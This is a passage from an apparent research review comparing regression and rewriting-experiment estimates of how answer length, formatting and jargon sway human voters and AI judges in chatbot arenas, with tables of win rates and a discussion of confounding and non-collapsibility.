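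Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared how strongly each feature correlated with the preferred answer in rewritten pairs and in ordinary pairs. The correlation for length was about the same in both, while the rewritten pairs showed a much higher correlation for structure and a lower one for jargon. Part of the difference for structure would appear even if people's tastes were identical, because every rewritten pair was meant to differ in structure, whereas many ordinary pairs don't, and pairs without a difference pull the correlation towards zero.

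The agreement on length may be weak evidence about arena voters. People disliked the longer rewrites, so a similar correlation in the training data probably means that longer answers weren't favored there either, whereas longer answers usually win in the arenas. The training data also mix several sources, including OffsetBias, a collection intended to make automatic judges less biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human but don't report how many came from people, so some of the difference between the two columns could come from how people's judgments differ from those of whatever else produced the labels.

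The training data also covered a broader range of tasks than the experiment, which tested length, structure and jargon on single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena. The experiment's paid raters lived in the United States and the United Kingdom.

### Two comparisons with AI judges

Two further studies compare associations with experimental results when the judge is a language model. These studies can't show what people prefer, but they can show when an association is a good guide to an effect, and researchers can collect many more judgments from a model than from people.

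Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models. The naive estimates from simple averages were much larger than the rewriting estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

In one case, this difference changes how well an attempted fix appears to have worked. NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to the rewriting estimates, the new model reduced the preference for length less than it first appeared to, and the fix may have made it penalize complexity.

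The gap that Reber and colleagues found is a poor guide to the size of the error in Arena's length coefficient. The naive method is much cruder than Arena's regression because it pools answers to different prompts and ignores who wrote them, while Arena compares answers to the same prompt and accounts for each model's strength. The long and short answers in a dataset may also differ more in length than an answer and its rewrite do, which would enlarge the naive estimate even without confounding.

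In the other study, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, the regression predicted the experimental results well. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. They fitted a logistic regression with features such as a number's size or a name's popularity, then built minimal pairs, which differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. The regression's predictions correlated with the minimal-pair results at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

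The regression was much more informative than raw win rates. Multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of ordinary comparisons, depending on the judge, but in minimal pairs they had reported gains of 31% to 35% over a baseline of 50%. One likely reason for the difference is that multiples of ten end in a zero, so their digits tend to have a low sum, and most judges tended to choose the number with the higher sum.

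Numbers and names suit regression unusually well. A number can't be more or less thorough, and researchers can list most of the properties that might make one appealing, whereas an answer to a legal question can be better in ways nobody has measured. Even so, the regression's predictions were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points for numbers and 7.8 for names. Errors of this size would matter a great deal in an arena, since LMSYS's length coefficient implies a lead of only 6.2 points over an even split.

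### The human estimates on one scale

The next table gives the main human estimates as the chance that a version with more of an attribute beats an otherwise equal version. For Bharadwaj and colleagues, it uses the estimated single votes.

| Source | Method | Change in style | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Regression | Length, one standard deviation of the relative difference (size not reported) | 56.2% |
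| Caoui | Regression | About 1,200 more tokens | 52.1% |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Regression | Length, one standard deviation of the token difference (size not reported) | 52.0% |
| *JudgmentBench* | Regenerated documents | Roughly 1.3 to 2 times as long | 63% |
| Wu and Aji | Separately written answers | About 100 words instead of 50 | 63% (crowd), 71% (educated readers) |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Padding by hand | 755 words instead of 268 | 64% |
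| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Double rewriting | Longer (size not reported) | About 43% |
| LMSYS | Regression | Bold, one standard deviation of the relative difference | 50.5% |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Regression | Bold, one standard deviation of the difference in spans | 52.6% |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Double rewriting | More structure | About 74% |
| Soumik | Markdown or prose | Whole layout | 57% (60 votes) |

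The figure from Goldberg and colleagues is not a win rate, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

The experimental estimates for length vary more than the regression estimates. They range from 43% to 71%, and most are higher than the regression estimates. The size of the length changes in the experiments doesn't fully explain this gap, because the regression predictions are also lower for changes of the same size. If one standard deviation of LMSYS's relative length difference is 0.3, as assumed earlier, the LMSYS coefficient predicts that an answer twice as long as its rival wins 56.9% of the time. Wu and Aji found 63% and 71% for such a change. For a 755-word answer compared with a 268-word one, the prediction is 59.7%, while the experimental result was 64%. A smaller standard deviation would bring the predictions closer to the experimental results.

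### Content as a hidden cause

The invented example earlier showed how unmeasured thoroughness can make a regression overestimate the effect of length. The reward-model results of Reber and colleagues fit this explanation, as do the French estimates that shrink when the regression controls for the AI models.

Jargon may be the clearest case of this divergence with human raters. A model that understands a subject will often use the right technical terms, so jargon can accompany quality in ordinary data. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o added technical language for its own sake, for example by turning "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People may well like expertise and dislike this kind of writing. If so, the regression and experimental estimates have different signs partly because they concern different kinds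 of jargon.

Hidden causes can also push a regression estimate down. For example, a model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, which would make some bad answers unusually long. Zilinskas and colleagues list correctness, refusals and conversation history among the influences their controls don't remove. Without measurements of these, the overall direction of the error is a matter of judgment, though most researchers who discuss length expect the estimate to be too high.

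Confounding can't explain every result in the table. If it were the only explanation, padding that adds no information would have a smaller effect than the arena coefficient predicts, but the padded reviews did better than predicted.

### Padding and added information

Added information probably raised the results of Wu and Aji and of *JudgmentBench*, where a language model wrote each longer version afresh.

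The legal data provide a rough check on how much useful content came with the extra length in the original documents. Lawyers also scored documents against checklists that other legal experts had written for each task. The better document, which was nearly always longer, scored higher in only 54.2% of comparisons, whereas lawyers who compared documents directly preferred it in 66.9%. The added text apparently earned few extra points, which makes it more plausible that length itself swayed the direct comparisons. However, a checklist can miss a subtle argument or a useful warning.

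AI judges differ in how well they distinguish padding from information. The GPT-4 judge described earlier tended to choose detailed answers and reject repetitive ones. Hu and colleagues repeated their tests with two versions of Llama 3. The larger one behaved like GPT-4, but the smaller one chose the longer, copy-pasted answers significantly more often. Weak judges may therefore be more likely than strong ones to reward length that adds no information.

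Added information doesn't neatly explain why the human experiments' results differ either. The reviews did well without gaining any information, while the rewrites in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment did badly even though they could gain some, as the example about exercise did.

### Where the lengthening starts

Extra words are more likely to help an answer that is too short than one that is already complete. A single regression coefficient averages over both situations, while an experiment may test only one. The experimental estimate can then be higher or lower than the coefficient, depending on which answers the researchers start with.

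In the French votes, the association between length and winning was about seven times as large among shorter answers as among longer ones. Wu and Aji started from answers of about 50 words, which left plenty of room for improvement. Bharadwaj and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to respond "in the most helpful way", then told it to make the result longer. If the first response was already complete, the addition had little chance of helping. This would make their estimate lower than one from an arena, where some answers are too short.

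*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, found a pattern that could reflect such a limit. People were somewhat more likely to choose the longer answer as the gap in length grew, but this preference weakened once the gap exceeded 100 words. Answers could be at most 300 words long. The researchers suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish because language models wrote poorly in some of the languages, so bad text may explain the weaker preference instead.

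Starting length can't fully explain the divergence. The reviews in the padding experiment already averaged 268 words, and pasting in more text still raised their ratings.

### How noticeable the change is

An experiment that draws attention to style can give it more weight than it has in ordinary use. Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence that asking raters about a property makes it count more in their overall judgment. They collected overall quality ratings from one group that also checked the answers for specific errors and from another that hadn't seen the list of errors. The first group's overall ratings followed the errors more closely.

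The instructions and side-by-side display that Bharadwaj and colleagues used probably increased the apparent effect of structure in the same way.

For padding, a side-by-side display could have the opposite effect by making the padding obvious. Goldberg and colleagues showed each person only one version of a review. This difference in design could explain much of the gap between their 64% and the 43% for lengthened answers, but the texts, the raters and the kind of padding also differed, so it is hard to be sure.

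Zilinskas and colleagues propose a test based on research into learning materials. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, highlighting and similar cues improved learning on average and drew people's eyes to the relevant material. If markup works this way in an arena, randomly adding it should change votes more after one exchange than after several, which would match the weaker association between bold text and votes in longer conversations. Cues may also win votes by making an answer easier to use, in which case markup would have a real effect and voters would not be mistaken to favor it.

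### Raters and questions

Even within one profession, people differed in how often they chose the longer text. In the original *JudgmentBench* comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the document the researchers considered better, which was nearly always the longer one, 74.3% of the time. Those with at least 20 years of experience, of whom there were only seven, did so 55.7% of the time. An experiment with very senior raters might therefore find a smaller effect of length. But because length and quality coincided, the senior lawyers may instead have disagreed with the researchers about which document was better.

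The lawyers' times don't support hurried reading as the main reason for preferring longer documents, even though the median comparison took less than two minutes. Judgments that took longer than the median favored the better, longer document 70.8% of the time, against 64.9% for faster ones. If haste had been the main reason, the faster judgments should have favored the longer document more often.

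The wording of the question can also affect preferences, at least for AI judges. Blumer and colleagues asked for a preference in 50 slightly different ways and found that the wording strengthened or weakened particular preferences. When they asked which of two names the model would "put first", it overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically. Arena visitors, paid raters and lawyers all receive different instructions, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. It is hard to predict which way the instructions shift the results without testing them on the same answers.

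### Features that change together

A regression is meant to estimate a separate coefficient for each attribute, but in an experiment, an instruction such as "make it more structured" can change several attributes at once. When it does, the experimental estimate should be larger than the regression coefficient for lists or bold text alone.

Adding up the coefficients makes the comparison fairer. In the full French regression of Zilinskas and colleagues, an answer one standard deviation ahead on bold, headers and lists together would win 54.7% of the time, or 58.1% without the controls for length and language. The 2024 coefficients from LMSYS give 51.8% with length in the regression and 55.3% without it. All four figures are well below the 74% estimated from the rewriting experiment.

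The structured and plain versions may have been more than one standard deviation apart, but with the French coefficients, the structured version would need to lead by roughly three to six standard deviations on every attribute to reach 74%. Formatting attributes might also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, for instance if bold text helps more under headers. Zilinskas and colleagues tested all ten pairs of formatting attributes, and no interaction remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

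It seems more likely that the rewriting changed other things, such as how clearly the answer was organized, or that the raters' instructions made structure unusually important to them. The apparent error in the instruction for removing structure, described earlier, would have had the opposite effect by leaving the two versions more alike.

The choice of controls similarly affects the length coefficient. The French length coefficient was largest when the regression contained only length and formatting, and shrank substantially once it included the language measures. Several of these measures overlap with length, so the smaller coefficient may describe the effect of making an answer longer without changing its ratio of different words to total words, which hardly ever happens. Controls that overlap with an attribute can therefore push its coefficient below the effect an experiment would find.

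### Why odds ratios change without any confounding

Logistic coefficients also depend on what else the regression includes, even when there is no confounding. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Suppose that an arena randomly shows half of its visitors a formatted version of an answer and the other half a plain one. Half of the battles pit a strong answer against a weak rival, and half do the reverse. Formatting doubles the odds of winning in both:

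| Battles (invented numbers) | Plain version wins | Formatted version wins | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong answer, weak rival | 80.0% | 88.9% | 2.00 |
| Weak answer, strong rival | 20.0% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| Both kinds together | 50.0% | 61.1% | 1.57 |

A regression that accounts for the strength of the answers gives an odds ratio of 2.00, while an experimental estimate that pools all the votes gives 1.57. Both are correct, and randomization has ruled out confounding. They differ because a pooled odds ratio, unlike a pooled percentage-point gain, is not generally the average of the separate ones. Formatting adds 8.9 percentage points in one kind of battle and 13.3 in the other, and the pooled gain of 11.1 points is their average.

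Non-collapsibility makes the estimated effect larger in a regression with many controls than in a pooled experiment. It has only a minor influence on the estimates in this section, and it can't reverse a preference for longer answers. If the omitted influences on the vote vary with a standard deviation of one logit, the coefficient shrinks by about 14%. That would lower LMSYS's length coefficient from 0.249 to about 0.215, and the corresponding win rate from 56.2% to 55.3%.

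Non-collapsibility also can't explain why the French estimates for bold text fell as Zilinskas and colleagues added controls. It would have made them rise slightly, so the fall must come from bold text's correlation with the other attributes.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using the regression to predict the win probability in each arena battle with and without a given difference in style, then averaging the change. This average is usually smaller than the figures in the table of human estimates, which assumes evenly matched answers. For example, LMSYS's length coefficient adds 6.2 percentage points to a 50% chance of winning, but 3.7 to an 80% chance.
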